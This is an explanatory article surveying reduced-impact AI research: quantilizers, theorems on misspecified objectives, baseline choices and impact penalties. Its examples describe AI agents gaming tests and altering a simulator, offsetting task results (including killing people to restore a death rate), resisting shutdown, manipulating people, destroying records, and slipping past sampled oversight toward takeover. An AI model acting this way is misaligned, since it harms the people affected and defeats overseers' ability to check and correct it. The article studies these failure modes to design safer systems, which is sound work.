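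*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to sequences of decisions, using Markov decision processes (MDPs), a standard model of an agent acting step by step. The post gives an algorithm that finds the agent's policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem, so the task isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. The designer still needs a base distribution they can trust.

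Like a satisficer, a quantilizer could build a maximiser. MIRI replies that it will avoid this if delegating to a maximiser is very unlikely under the base distribution. According to *Embedded Agency*, however, a quantilizer has no special reason to keep its method when it improves itself or builds new agents. The protection from the base distribution also depends on whose behaviour it describes. Shopkeepers hardly ever write optimising programs, but software engineers do so every day, and a designer would want to include the engineers' behaviour for an AI that writes software.

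### A theorem about badly specified goals

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the general worry a mathematical form for "consequentialist" objectives, which score only the outcome, not how the agent reached it. The alternative is to score the actions themselves, for example by how closely they match what a human did.

In the model, the designer's true preferences r\* give every outcome a score between −1 and 1. These preferences are too complex to write down, so the agent uses an approximation, r̂, called the proxy. The agent learns how its environment responds, then follows the policy (plan of action) with the highest expected proxy score. V̂ is that policy's expected *true* score.

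One definition of catastrophe uses two reference values. The contemporary value, V₀, is the best expected true score from a policy chosen without information about the environment or the designer's preferences. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network falls over, which is useless but harmless. The primordial value, V̄, is the best expected true score when a fully capable agent maximises a goal that contains no information about the environment or those preferences. Such an agent might rearrange the world into something nobody would recognise. The safety threshold, V†, lies between the two values, and a score below it is catastrophic.

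Their main theorem gives a necessary condition for staying at or above the threshold. If V̂ ≥ V†, then

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

The left-hand side is the mutual information between the proxy and the true preferences, or roughly how many bits the designer must communicate. The term p is the probability that a capable agent would bring about an outcome if it tried, taken for the outcome where that probability is highest. σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true score when the agent pursues the uninformed goal. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are, here applied to two coins that land heads with the probabilities shown. D grows as V̄ + σ̄/2 approaches zero.

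The factor 1/p arises because the agent needs alternatives when it can't bring about the outcome the proxy ranks highest. The proxy can be thought of as a ranked list of outcomes, which the agent goes down until it finds one it can bring about. If each outcome is attainable with probability one in a million, the agent will typically go through about a million entries, so the designer has to make sure that roughly the first million are safe.

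One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its proxy objective rewards few outages and good results in simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The utility company could forbid both tricks once it knew about them, but it could not list every trick in advance. By contrast, an agent that took random actions would struggle to get any of its code accepted.

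How discouraging the theorem is depends on numbers that nobody has measured. If V† is 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001 and p is one in a billion, the bound is about four billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which would not by itself stop a large company. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive amount by supposing that a single outcome for the coding agent, a complete record of future prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes to specify. The designer might then need millions or billions of these records.

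The theorem also depends on assuming that the true scores of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, so an agent that learns one outcome is terrible learns nothing about any other. Real preferences do not satisfy this assumption, since a single preference such as "nobody dies" applies to an enormous number of outcomes.

A second theorem groups outcomes with the same score into cells and gives a similar bound. Marklund and colleagues argue that the bound remains large, but their argument assumes that the outcomes in a cell are all attainable in the same circumstances. If a cell is broad enough for a capable agent to reach it in nearly any circumstances, 1/p is close to 1 rather than in the millions.

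They also assume that the true preferences are independent of which outcome distributions the agent can attain, and that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. Because of this last assumption, the theorem doesn't apply directly to an AI with an impact penalty, since the penalty's baseline depends on the environment. The theorem is therefore not evidence for or against reduced impact.

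### Limiting capability by the right amount

A further theorem, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent that doesn't maximise as hard as it can. Let P₀ be a policy picked at random from the best uninformed ones. The agent chooses a distribution P over policies to maximise

λ × (expected proxy score) − D(P ‖ P₀)

Here λ is the optimisation pressure and is unrelated to the penalty weight μ. The agent stays close to the harmless starting policies when λ is small and comes closer to full maximisation as λ grows.

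However few bits the designer can supply, some combination of a proxy and a λ above zero gives an expected true score higher than V₀. The theorem requires only that some of the starting policies have a chance of being truly better than others. Limiting capability by the right amount can therefore make the agent useful as well as avoid disaster.

The theorem doesn't establish the size of the gain, which could be tiny. It also doesn't give the designer a way to find the right λ, a problem much like choosing q for a quantilizer. Developers already use two rough versions of the method when they keep a language model close to its original form during later training and when they stop that training early.

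### A change to the definition of catastrophe

In a later paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund and colleagues criticise a definition they used in an early version of this work. That definition used the expected result of a maximally competent agent with a goal unrelated to human preferences as its low reference point, which is the idea behind the primordial value. They now call this problematic because whether that result is catastrophic depends on what such an agent would do to the world. Anyone who assumes it would do something terrible is already assuming much of what the argument is meant to establish.

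Their replacement is the orthogonal value, V⊥, the true value of a very simple random course of events that has no connection with the designer's preferences. In the computer game Minecraft, this might be a world of randomly placed blocks in which nobody's city exists. The other reference point is V∅, the value of the no-agent baseline. A result V is then η-catastrophic, for a number η between 0 and 1, if

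V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅

In a small grid world, the calculated baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. A result of 3.9 or less would be 0.5-catastrophic, meaning the agent had undone at least half of the difference between the two values.

This definition makes no assumption about how a misaligned agent behaves, so a theorem that uses the primordial value doesn't automatically show whether a capable agent with a slightly wrong goal would produce an outcome that bad.

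### Disputed premises

The argument for large impact holds only if the AI chooses like a maximiser, a drastic plan is available to it, and that plan improves its chance of success after the AI allows for human resistance.

Some people deny that drastic plans would help with goals that are narrow in both scale and time. An AI that has to make a million paperclips by midnight has either succeeded or failed by then, and it gains nothing from further checking. Asking for the paperclips "as soon as possible" is less safe, because the AI could deliver them and then recount them forever. A goal that repeats every year may also discourage excessive checking. If the AI seized the planet's resources to check this year's paperclips, people could fight back. After thousands of recounts, that risk is a greater threat to next year's production than a remaining error in the count.

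This seems to address endless checking well, but it is a weaker answer to the choice between 0.99 and 0.9999. A midnight deadline limits what the AI can do, but a superintelligent AI might still do a great deal in a day, and it would not care what state it left the world in. A yearly goal also gives it a lasting reason to protect its factory from people. The threat of resistance deters the AI only while people have a realistic chance of winning.

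Another reply is that the AI may have no route to taking control. Limiting what an AI is able to do is called "option control", as distinct from "motivation control", which means shaping what it wants. If none of the AI's available actions has a real chance of leading to a takeover, its motives don't affect the risk of one. People could make the AI's surroundings more secure, or inspect its actions and block harmful ones in time.

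Inspection has to be thorough. If an AI needs only five bad actions to escape and overseers check one action in a thousand, it has a 99.5% chance of avoiding every check. It might also use a strategy that no human would think of or recognise. People would probably need other advanced AIs to watch a superintelligent one, and those AIs might cooperate with it. Option control therefore looks more promising for systems around human level than for the systems Armstrong had in mind. Option control also doesn't rule out a large impact that falls short of a takeover.

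The third dispute is about whether advanced AI will be a maximiser. Marklund and colleagues note that developers often train an AI by reinforcement learning, stop early and deploy it with fixed parameters. Such a system isn't explicitly maximising a consequentialist objective when people use it. For example, a language model writing an e-mail produces text as its training has shaped it to, and it need not compare all possible futures to find the one with the highest score.

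The most serious objection to applying the argument to current systems is that the choice between 0.99 and 0.9999 only matters to an agent that cares about a difference of less than one percentage point. An AI that usually does what seems normal for the task would bend the wire. But an AI doesn't have to be a perfect maximiser to behave badly. Marklund and colleagues mention reports of coding agents that changed tests to pass them, and the work on retargetable agents suggests that less exact ways of choosing can also favour gaining resources.

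Cheating on a test is still much less extreme than seizing a power grid to protect a paperclip. Some researchers worry that fixed systems may behave as if they were maximising something, particularly on long tasks. Marklund and colleagues do not determine when such systems are safe.

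## Choosing the world to compare with

The designer first has to choose a baseline, the world to compare the actual one with. Without a baseline, the AI would be penalized for every change, including changes in the weather. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020), DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna, posting as Vika, explains that the baseline describes what happens by default, not what should happen. If a stranger dies of a heart attack while the AI is idle, the death belongs in the baseline because the AI didn't cause it, even if people would have liked the AI to prevent it.

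### The world in which the AI never started

Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world in which the AI runs with one in which it never turns on. To define the second world, they make the start depend on chance. The start signal travels along a wire that passes through something noisy, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through and the AI starts, and ¬X ("not X") is the event that the gas blocks the signal and the AI stays off. The AI has a low impact if the world given X is not too different from the world given ¬X.

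Telling the AI to imagine that it doesn't exist is ambiguous, because there are many ways for an AI not to exist. Its developer might have gone bankrupt, or a war might have cut off the electricity. Those worlds would differ from the actual one for reasons that have nothing to do with the AI's actions. A blocked signal avoids this problem because it is one definite event, and noise in a gas has no connection with the developer's finances.

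The chance event also lets the AI use ordinary conditional probability, which is undefined for events with probability zero. The designers can make the chance of a blocked signal as small as they like, as long as it stays above zero, because a forecast of what follows from an event doesn't depend on how likely the event is. The AI will therefore almost certainly start and make paperclips for its designers. Armstrong and Levinstein mention causal and counterfactual reasoning as alternatives, but choose conditional probability because it is simpler.

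Armstrong's 2013 post, *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, divides the system into a master AI and a disciple AI. Such a division could help if the master designs the disciple and a chance event then determines whether the disciple starts. The master could forecast a world without the disciple as it would forecast a world without any other machine, and it would never have to reason about its own absence. But the master exists in both worlds, so the comparison would leave out anything it did except through the disciple. The designers would have to restrain the master in some other way.

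Armstrong and Levinstein also box the AI, so that people outside can't react to the news that it has started.

### Trying again after a blocked signal

If the AI failed to start, the people who had spent years building it would probably press the button again. The ¬X world would then contain the same AI, running ten minutes late. If the AI took over the world, it would be comparing the result with a world that it took over ten minutes later, so its impact would seem tiny.

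People might also react strangely to an event they had thought almost impossible. If the chance of a blocked signal was one in a billion, they might decide that all their models were wrong, and the ¬X world would no longer resemble ordinary life without the AI.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest dealing with this by a method like the one in *Humans get different counterfactuals*, which adds a second filter. The start signal first meets an event Y, which lets it through 99% of the time, and then meets X, which blocks it with a tiny probability ε. People can't tell which filter blocked the signal. If the AI doesn't start, the probability that Y was responsible is

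P(¬Y | ¬Y or ¬X) ≈ 1 − 100ε

With ε at one in a million, people would be 99.99% sure that Y had blocked the signal. Y has a 1% chance of happening, so it would give them no reason to abandon their view of the world. It is also likely enough to be worth planning for, so people could commit in advance to leaving the AI off. The AI still uses ¬X as its baseline, but the people in that world behave as if ¬Y had happened.

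The filter has to fool only the humans, not the AI. It isn't suitable if ¬X is terrible, and it depends on people keeping their commitment, which would be hard for a company whose competitors were about to start their own AI.

If the AI does nothing, the people might also give up on it and build a different one, which a comment on *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures* describes as a likely result. If the new AI is similar, it will also predict what would happen if it did nothing and its developers replaced it, and it is unclear where the series would end. A related problem arises when two AIs each count the other as a replacement.

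### Comparing with the starting state

A world in which the AI was never started is hard to use in an experiment, because a program would have to predict how people would respond when the machine failed to start. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares three baselines that a program can calculate in a small simulated world.

In one of their worlds, a vase sits on a conveyor belt and breaks if it reaches the end. A robot gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and the designers want it to do so and then leave the vase alone.

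The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the robot began. It requires no prediction, since the robot only has to remember what it first saw. It also works well where only the robot's actions change anything. The vase was intact at the start, so the robot can earn its reward and keep the vase intact with the same action. In the experiments, the robot behaved well with the vase under every penalty that used this baseline.

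Krakovna and colleagues then replaced the vase with a dish of sushi in a restaurant. A hungry person eats the sushi if it reaches the end of the belt. The robot now earns its reward by reaching a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it touches the dish. But nobody can return the sushi to its starting state once the person has eaten it, so the robot has a reason to take it off the belt first.

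Interference means stopping other people or natural processes from changing the world in order to keep it at the baseline. With the starting state as the baseline, two of the three ways of measuring change led the robot to interfere and score 0 out of a possible 1. A robot with no penalty scored 0.8, so these penalties made the robot's behaviour worse. The third measure avoided interference only because its penalty had no influence on the robot's choice. It counted only whether the robot could get back to the starting state, which was impossible whatever the robot did, so the penalty was always at its maximum.

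Naiff and Goel set aside the starting-state baseline because the real world constantly changes on its own. A household robot that used this baseline would have a reason to keep the family from eating dinner.

### Comparing with a robot that never acts

A designer can avoid counting the eaten sushi as the robot's effect by comparing the actual world with the inaction baseline, which is the world as it would be if the robot had done nothing from the beginning. The baseline advances along with the actual world, so after ten steps the program compares the actual world with the one that would exist if the robot had done nothing for ten steps.

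A world in which the AI does nothing is close to Armstrong and Levinstein's never-started world, but the two can differ. For example, a robot that does nothing may be standing in a doorway, when it would still be in its packaging if it had never been started. The do-nothing world has the practical advantage that a simulator can easily compute the effects of a null action, the action that counts as doing nothing.

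In the restaurant, the person eats the sushi in both worlds, so the robot gets no penalty for letting it happen. All three measures gave near-optimal results there with this baseline.

Comparing the world with one where the robot did nothing can give the robot a reason to undo its rescue of the vase. In that baseline, the vase falls off the belt and breaks, so the actual world differs from it for as long as the saved vase stays intact. Suppose the robot loses 1 point per step for this difference in an episode of 20 steps. If it leaves the saved vase off the belt, it keeps about 30 of its 50 points. If it collects the reward and immediately puts the vase back on the belt, the vase soon breaks, the penalty stops, and the robot keeps more than 40 points.

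This is called offsetting, which means undoing the wanted results of a task so that the world returns to the baseline. The robots in the experiments did this under several of the penalties. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 for each penalty and kept whichever gave the best results, so a poor choice among those weights did not cause the offsetting.

Some versions avoided offsetting because they penalised only changes that made something impossible to reach. The robot could always put the vase back on the belt, so taking it off brought no penalty and gave the robot no reason to undo it. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of the experiments, describes the measure of change as a filter on the baseline's properties. A designer who also wanted to penalise reversible changes would lose this protection.

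Yudkowsky gives a much more harmful example of offsetting. In Arbital's version, an AI must cure cancer with as little impact as possible, compared with a null action. It treats the global death rate as one of the quantities it should leave unchanged, so after curing cancer it kills enough people in other ways to keep the annual number of deaths the same as if it had done nothing.

The world in which the AI was never started has the same fault as a baseline, because people would have kept dying of cancer there too. Boxing the AI and choosing X well make the baseline easier to define, but the AI would still have a reason to return the world to it.

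### Comparing one action at a time

Offsetting raises the robot's score because the robot would otherwise keep losing points for something it did earlier. The stepwise inaction baseline avoids this incentive by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, given everything that has happened so far.

When the robot reaches for the vase, doing nothing would leave the vase on the belt, so the robot may get a penalty for lifting it off. At the next step the vase is already safe, and doing nothing would keep it safe. Any penalty therefore comes only once, at the same time as the reward, and the robot has no reason to put the vase back. Similarly, once an AI had cured cancer, its baseline would already include the lower death rate.

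*Towards a New Impact Measure*, which penalises changes in what an agent can achieve, makes the same point with the example of a plan to open a door, walk across a room and sit down. The agent first compares opening the door with waiting. It then compares opening the door and walking across the room with opening the door and waiting, and does the same for sitting down. It adds up the penalties from these comparisons. None of them is negative, so a later action can't cancel the penalty for an earlier one.

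In its simplest form, this baseline misses delayed effects. Suppose a robot puts a safe vase *on* the belt. The vase is still intact immediately afterwards, so the robot gets no penalty. When the vase falls and breaks a few steps later, the robot still gets no penalty, because the vase would have fallen even if the robot had done nothing at that moment.

The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, a forecast of what would happen if the robot did nothing from then on. The program makes one forecast from the state after the robot's action and another from the state that would have resulted if it had done nothing. If the robot has put the vase on the belt, the vase breaks in the first forecast but not in the second, so the program penalizes the robot straight away.

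If the program compares the two futures at only one later time, it misses anything that happens after that. Krakovna and colleagues instead add up the differences at every future step, giving less weight to later ones. With this addition, the stepwise baseline avoided both interference and offsetting under every measure they tried.

Krakovna and colleagues tested their robots in a simulated world, using a perfect model of that world to calculate what would happen if a robot did nothing. A real AI would have to predict this, and it would get no penalty for a delayed effect that it failed to foresee. The researchers present their tests as a bare minimum for an agent to be safe and useful, and acknowledge that there may be other bad incentives they haven't considered.

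### When the AI should undo what it did

Rollouts penalize the AI for delayed effects, but they don't give it a reason to prevent those effects later. Vika gives the example of a robot that has to open the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, strangers can walk into the house. But once the door is open, doing nothing would leave it open, so the robot gains nothing by closing it.

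In a more serious example, a car gets a reward for reaching the end of a straight road. Once it has accelerated, it keeps moving unless it brakes. The light ahead is red and a pedestrian is crossing. When the car accelerates, the rollout predicts that it will hit the pedestrian, and the car is penalized immediately. From then on, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome. Braking doesn't cancel the earlier penalty, and it probably adds another because it changes the default outcome.

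With the inaction baseline, the car compares the result with a world in which it never moved and the pedestrian is alive, so it has a reason to stop. Stopping at the light is a kind of offsetting, since it undoes the effect of accelerating. A baseline that gives no reason to offset therefore keeps the robot from destroying the rescued vase but also keeps the car from saving the pedestrian.

Armstrong commented that the stepwise penalty is time-inconsistent, meaning that an agent can change its mind about which course is best merely because it has reached a later point in its plan. A designer therefore can't judge this penalty only by which complete plan scores highest at the start.

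Vika proposes returning to the inaction baseline and changing the task reward. The robot might get 1 point for every step that the vase is off the belt, instead of 50 points when it lifts the vase. If the penalty for the difference is half a point per step, the robot gains by leaving the vase off the belt. If the penalty is more than 1 point per step, the robot has no reason to lift the vase, which is useless but at least doesn't end with a broken vase.

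This works for results that the designer has remembered to put in the reward. It doesn't clearly help with the cancer cure. An AI rewarded for every year without cancer would have a reason to keep the cure, but it could still bring the death rate back up by other means. The designer would have to include the lives saved by the cure in the reward as well.

Another option is to restart the inaction baseline whenever the AI gets its reward. After the robot has rescued the vase, the new baseline begins with the vase already safe. Restarting would also make earlier side effects part of the baseline, so the program has to use rollouts at that point to detect any damage still to come. This method suits tasks with occasional, clear rewards. If the reward for a cancer cure arrived only after five years of trials, the AI would still have an incentive to offset during those years.

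Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise in which the AI plans over a limited period and compares the whole plan with doing nothing for that period. Over a short period, the AI would have a reason to close a door it had opened. They worry more about the AI reversing old changes than recent ones, because people may have made decisions that depend on old changes. For example, demolishing a bridge after ten years would cut off people who had built houses on the other side. The penalty would still not cover effects that appear after the period ends.

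The stepwise baseline is also easier to use in training. A program can calculate it from the previous state alone, while the inaction baseline depends on how much time has passed since the start. Vika suggests ways around this, such as picking a state at random from a forecast of what would happen if the AI did nothing. Some of these need a fuller model of the world than the stepwise baseline does.

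### When doing nothing causes an accident

All the inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is harmless. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash. Spilling coffee over the seats makes no difference compared with a crash, so the car gets no penalty for it. The same applies to any task that is dangerous to abandon halfway, such as surgery.

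For the car, "keep following the road" would be a better default than "do nothing", but a surgical robot would need a different one. A safe default that suits every task is hard to define. In the discussion of Vika's post, a commenter suggests training a less capable policy to represent what normally happens, and comparing each of the AI's actions with what that policy would do. The result would depend on that policy's behavior, much as a quantilizer depends on its base distribution.

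Another suggestion in the same discussion is to compare each possible next state with the present one. The car would then count hitting a pedestrian as a much larger change than braking. But an AI that is running now, and could avoid being switched off, would also count its own shutdown as a large change, which would give it a strong reason to resist.

### Changes that other people make

In the examples so far, nobody responds to what the robot does. *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures*, by Alex Turner, considers a robot that pushes a vase aside to where a person can reach it. The person then decides to break it. If the robot had done nothing, the person could not have broken the vase, so under the inaction baseline the broken vase counts as part of the robot's impact.

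If the penalty includes such differences, the robot has a reason to stop the person from breaking the vase. Turner calls this form of interference clinginess. It can occur even with a baseline that moves forward in time, because people react to an AI's work. In one of Arbital's examples, an AI alters its programmers so that they do whatever they would have done if it had performed the null action.

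The designer could instead excuse the robot for changes that people choose to make. Turner worked out how to do this using simulations in which the person is free to react to the robot. But the robot could then use threats or persuasion to get someone to break the vase, without being penalized. *Towards a New Impact Measure* restates the dilemma. If the agent is held responsible for every effect, it tries to stop others from producing them, but if it isn't held responsible for what others do, it has an incentive to get them to do its "dirty work".

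To escape the dilemma, the penalty would have to distinguish between the robot forcing a person at gunpoint to break a vase and a person deciding to break it after the robot has moved it. Turner couldn't find a way to do this without deciding which kinds of influence are acceptable, which depends on human values. He became more pessimistic about finding a short definition of impact, though he later argued that the trouble came from defining impact as effects on the world in the first place.

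One commenter replied that holding people back is itself a large effect, so an AI whose penalty includes human reactions might just learn not to influence people too much. This is plausible for an AI that would otherwise lock everyone in their homes, but less convincing for one that can quietly steer people back to what they would have done anyway, because the better it steers them, the closer the world stays to the baseline.

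The same commenter thought the choice of baseline affects which problem appears. The inaction baseline penalizes an AI for manipulating people, because doing so moves the world away from the baseline. With the stepwise baseline, once the AI has persuaded someone to do something, the person's later actions are part of what happens by default, so the AI isn't penalized for them. Rollouts can penalize the AI at the moment of persuasion, but only if it predicts how the person will respond.

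| Baseline | What the vase robot does | Main failures |
|---|---|---|
| The AI never started | May put the vase back after its reward | People try again after a blocked signal; offsetting |
| Starting state | Leaves the vase safe | Interference, such as taking a diner's sushi |
| Doing nothing from the start | May put the vase back after its reward | Offsetting; holding back people who react to the AI |
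| Doing nothing at this step | Leaves the vase safe | Misses delayed effects without rollouts; no reason to undo harm already under way |

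## Measuring how much the world has changed

Once the designer has chosen a baseline, they must turn the difference between it and the actual world into a single number, the impact penalty R. Simply counting everything that turns out differently would give nearly the same number whatever the AI does, because every action changes almost everything.

### Why counting effects fails

In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong considers a plant in his back garden. If it had belonged to another species, it would have interacted differently with the particles around it, and the differences would have spread quickly. Within eight minutes, about the time light takes to reach the sun, the sun's atoms would have been in different positions. Thinking of the wrong name for the plant would also have changed their positions.

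An AI that bends one piece of wire therefore disturbs as many particles as an AI that takes over the world. If R is the number of particles that end up somewhere different, it has the same value C for every plan, and each plan scores u − μC. Subtracting the same amount from every score leaves their order unchanged, so the AI still prefers seizing the power supply to bending the wire. If doing nothing carries no penalty, a large enough μ will make the AI do nothing, but no value of μ will make it choose to bend the wire.

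Measuring how far particles move has a similar fault. The weather is chaotic, so tiny differences grow into large ones. If bending a wire will eventually rearrange the whole atmosphere, steering a hurricane towards a city adds little to the AI's penalty, because bending the wire would have moved the air about as far anyway.

Another option is to ignore particles and look only at large objects. Naiff and Goel repeat Armstrong's argument against this. Suppose an AI realises that its work has slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that this will significantly change the planets' orbits within a billion years. By this measure, killing every human is a trivial change compared with moving that much mass. Naiff and Goel conclude that the designer has to specify which changes matter to people.

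An AI may not need to avoid every change that matters to people. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on election day. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, and partly for that reason votes for Alice instead of Bob. The election is so close that this vote makes Alice the winner. The breakfast had a large effect, but many other small events could also have swung the election. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore look for changes that someone could predict in advance from knowing that the AI was on, and propose four ways to measure them.

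### Sorting worlds into groups

Let P(w | X) be the probability of a world w given X, the event that the AI starts, and let P(w | ¬X) be its probability if the AI stays off. A full description of a world includes whether the AI was running, so every world has probability zero in one case or the other. If the AI compared the two distributions world by world, it would find no overlap, even if it did nothing after starting.

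Coarse-graining avoids this by treating worlds as the same when they agree on a chosen list of variables. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, along with millions or billions of others. If V_w is the list of values that these variables have in world w, the penalty is

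R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

This is the largest change in the probability of any group of worlds. The table gives an illustrative example with only four groups.

| Group | AI off | Quiet AI | Dominating AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.96 |
| **R** | | **0.01** | **0.86** |

The quiet AI changes no probability by more than 0.01. The dominating AI's goal is a world in group D, and it makes that outcome almost certain, so its R is 0.96 − 0.10 = 0.86.

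The number of groups grows very quickly with the number of variables. Even 300 yes-or-no variables give about 2 × 10^90 groups, more than the number of particles in the observable universe. To take over without a large penalty, an AI would have to keep all the variables close to their expected values at once. An AI that already controlled the world could set them to any values, so the aim is to penalize the first steps of a takeover heavily.

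The AI only estimates how likely the variables' values are, so nobody has to measure them. But the designer has to choose variables that don't obviously depend on whether the AI is on. This rules out the AI's own electricity consumption but allows a whole county's, if the AI's share is too small to notice.

The definitions can also be rough. The designer might define the stock exchange's closing numbers as the signal on a particular wire, which would still sort worlds into groups if the exchange closed and the wire carried only noise. A commenter on Armstrong's 2012 post objected that an AI might tamper with a sensor instead of leaving the world alone. The commenter argued that designers who could make an AI care about the actual amount of iron in the atmosphere, and not a sensor reading, would already have done much of the work of making it care about human preferences. Armstrong replied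 that iron and position are much easier to define than love. He seems right about the definitions, but he assumes that designers can connect a definition to the AI's picture of the world, and whether they can was the commenter's main concern.

Taking the maximum can miss large changes when there are many groups. Suppose that without the AI there are a trillion equally likely groups, and that the AI replaces them with a trillion entirely different ones. No group's probability changes by more than one in a trillion, so R is almost zero, although the two futures have nothing in common. The designer could instead add up all the differences and halve the total. This gives 1 for the trillion groups, and still gives 0.01 and 0.86 for the AIs in the table. But a sum can overstate the change, because faint traces of a quiet AI in millions of variables could together bring the total close to 1. Armstrong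 and Levinstein say that "softer" versions of the maximum could also work, but they don't develop one.

The designer must also decide when to make the comparison. Armstrong wanted to use the largest deviation at any moment, so that an AI couldn't escape the penalty by seizing the world and later putting the variables back. Naiff and Goel describe a later penalty that lacks this protection. At each step, it penalizes the AI for the change in distance from the baseline since the previous step. If the distances are 0, 5 and 0, the penalties are +5 and −5, which cancel. Ignoring the discount for later steps, only the final distance affects the total.

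Using the largest deviation at any moment makes the opposite mistake more likely. A commenter pointed out that the world will look very different in 100 million years if people use the AI for anything. Every useful plan would then get a high penalty, so the commenter suggested giving less weight to later times.

Some loopholes would probably remain. Armstrong accepted that an AI could in theory take over the cosmos while leaving every variable as expected, but said he wouldn't know where to start looking for a way around a few million varied constraints. A commenter replied that this didn't count in the design's favour, and quoted the computer scientist Tony Hoare's remark that a design can be so complicated that it has no *obvious* deficiencies. Armstrong's better argument is that the task is easy, so the AI gains very little from finding a loophole and could lose much more if the attempt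 fails. He suggested giving an AI as many resources as possible on toy problems and seeing whether it could get around the constraints.

### How much the AI matters to other goals

The second measure uses Armstrong's idea that a reduced-impact AI is an unimportant fact about the future. To test this, Armstrong and Levinstein take a large set 𝒰 of different utility functions, such as one that counts forests and another that counts happy children. They also take a large set ℱ of facts that could be true whether or not the AI is on. The penalty is

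R = max over u′ in 𝒰 and S in ℱ of |E(u′ | S and X) − E(u′ | S and ¬X)|

Here u′ is one of the other goals, S is a selection of the facts, and E is the expected value. If the expected score on the forest goal is 0.60 with the AI off and 0.59 with it on, the difference is 0.01. R is the largest difference for any goal and any selection of facts. The goals all need a common scale, or the one scored in the largest numbers will determine R.

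The facts catch effects that cancel out on average. Suppose the AI's plan will raise the forest score by 0.2 if next summer is wet and lower it by 0.2 if it is dry, and both are equally likely. The expected difference is zero. If S includes the fact that the summer is dry, the difference is 0.2, so the AI gets a penalty for the gamble. But the facts can't be too detailed. If they described the position of every air molecule, a sufficiently capable AI could work out which hurricane each of its actions would cause, and every action would again have a large impact.

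The choice of goals causes a similar difficulty. If 𝒰 contains every possible utility function, some will depend only on the position of one electron near the AI, and R will be high for any action. Armstrong and Levinstein exclude goals that depend directly on whether the AI is on, but a goal can depend on it indirectly. They suggest that the AI, or another superintelligence, could select goals likely to include everything people might value, and that designers could add others in case the selection missed something. This would justify leaving out goals about electrons, but people would have to trust the system that made the selection. It also brings back much of the work of describing human values, though a rough description might be good enough, since the AI only has to avoid disturbing the goals in 𝒰, not pursue them.

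*The mathematics of reduced impact* contains a variant that compares the importance of *other* facts. Ordinarily, the name of the next US president matters more than whether a complicated pattern of lights and sounds could take control of a human mind. If a superintelligent AI plans to take over this year, the second fact matters more, because the AI can exploit it and everyone will be dead before the election. Penalizing such reversals would restrict an AI to using facts that would have been important anyway, and in about the same proportions. Armstrong thought even a superintelligent AI would find this immensely hard to get around, but he had no clear way to calculate the importance of a fact.

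Later researchers kept the large set of goals but measured how well the agent itself could still achieve each one.

### How much evidence would reveal the AI

The third measure of an AI's impact is how easily a later observer could tell that the AI had been turned on. The same reasoning applies to people. If nobody today could tell from all the available evidence whether a particular person had lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably had very little impact.

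The observer in Armstrong and Levinstein's version is an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power and probabilities P. The AI can only estimate what this reasoner would conclude, and E′ is the expected value according to the AI's estimates. Let b be the background information from before the start, and let g be an event at some later time, perhaps 50 years on. The simplest version of the penalty is

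R = E′( |P(g | X, b) − P(g | ¬X, b)| )

R is zero if later events are equally likely with and without the AI. But an ideal observer who could examine everything might always find some trace. A second version therefore gives the observer only a random fraction ρ of the data, written g^ρ, and looks for the smallest fraction that would reveal the AI:

R = the smallest ρ for which E′( P(g^ρ | X, b) / P(g^ρ | ¬X, b) ) > 10, or for which the expected value of the inverse ratio is above 10

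The ratio compares how well the data fit the AI being on with how well they fit it being off. The threshold of 10 is somewhat arbitrary. Suppose there are a million pieces of data. If the AI has rebuilt the world, each piece might double the ratio, so four are enough to pass the threshold and ρ is 0.000004. If the AI has had little effect, each piece might raise the ratio by only 1%, so the observer needs 232 pieces and ρ is 0.000232.

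The formula therefore gives the quiet AI the higher R. It would reward an AI for leaving obvious traces if it were used unchanged in u − μR. A designer would have to reverse the scale, for example by using 1/ρ, which gives about 4,300 for the quiet AI and 250,000 for the other.

A more serious weakness of the third measure is that harmful effects can be hard to detect. An AI could poison a few people in a way that looked like heart disease, and an observer 50 years later might find nothing unusual. The penalty also gives the AI a reason to destroy records of what it did, although people need those records to find its mistakes.

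### Comparing the shape of two futures

The first three measures all depend on somebody choosing variables, goals or data. The fourth tries to avoid these choices by comparing the two probability distributions abstractly. Without a powerful AI, the future could go many different ways, so its probability is spread widely. An unrestricted AI would push the future towards the few outcomes it wants. In general form, the penalty is

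R = D( P(W | X), P(W | ¬X) )

where W is the set of possible worlds and D is some measure of how much two distributions differ. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest comparing their averages, variances and peaks. In the four-group example, the highest probability is 0.40 with the AI off, 0.41 with the quiet AI and 0.96 with the dominating AI, so even this crude comparison separates the two AIs.

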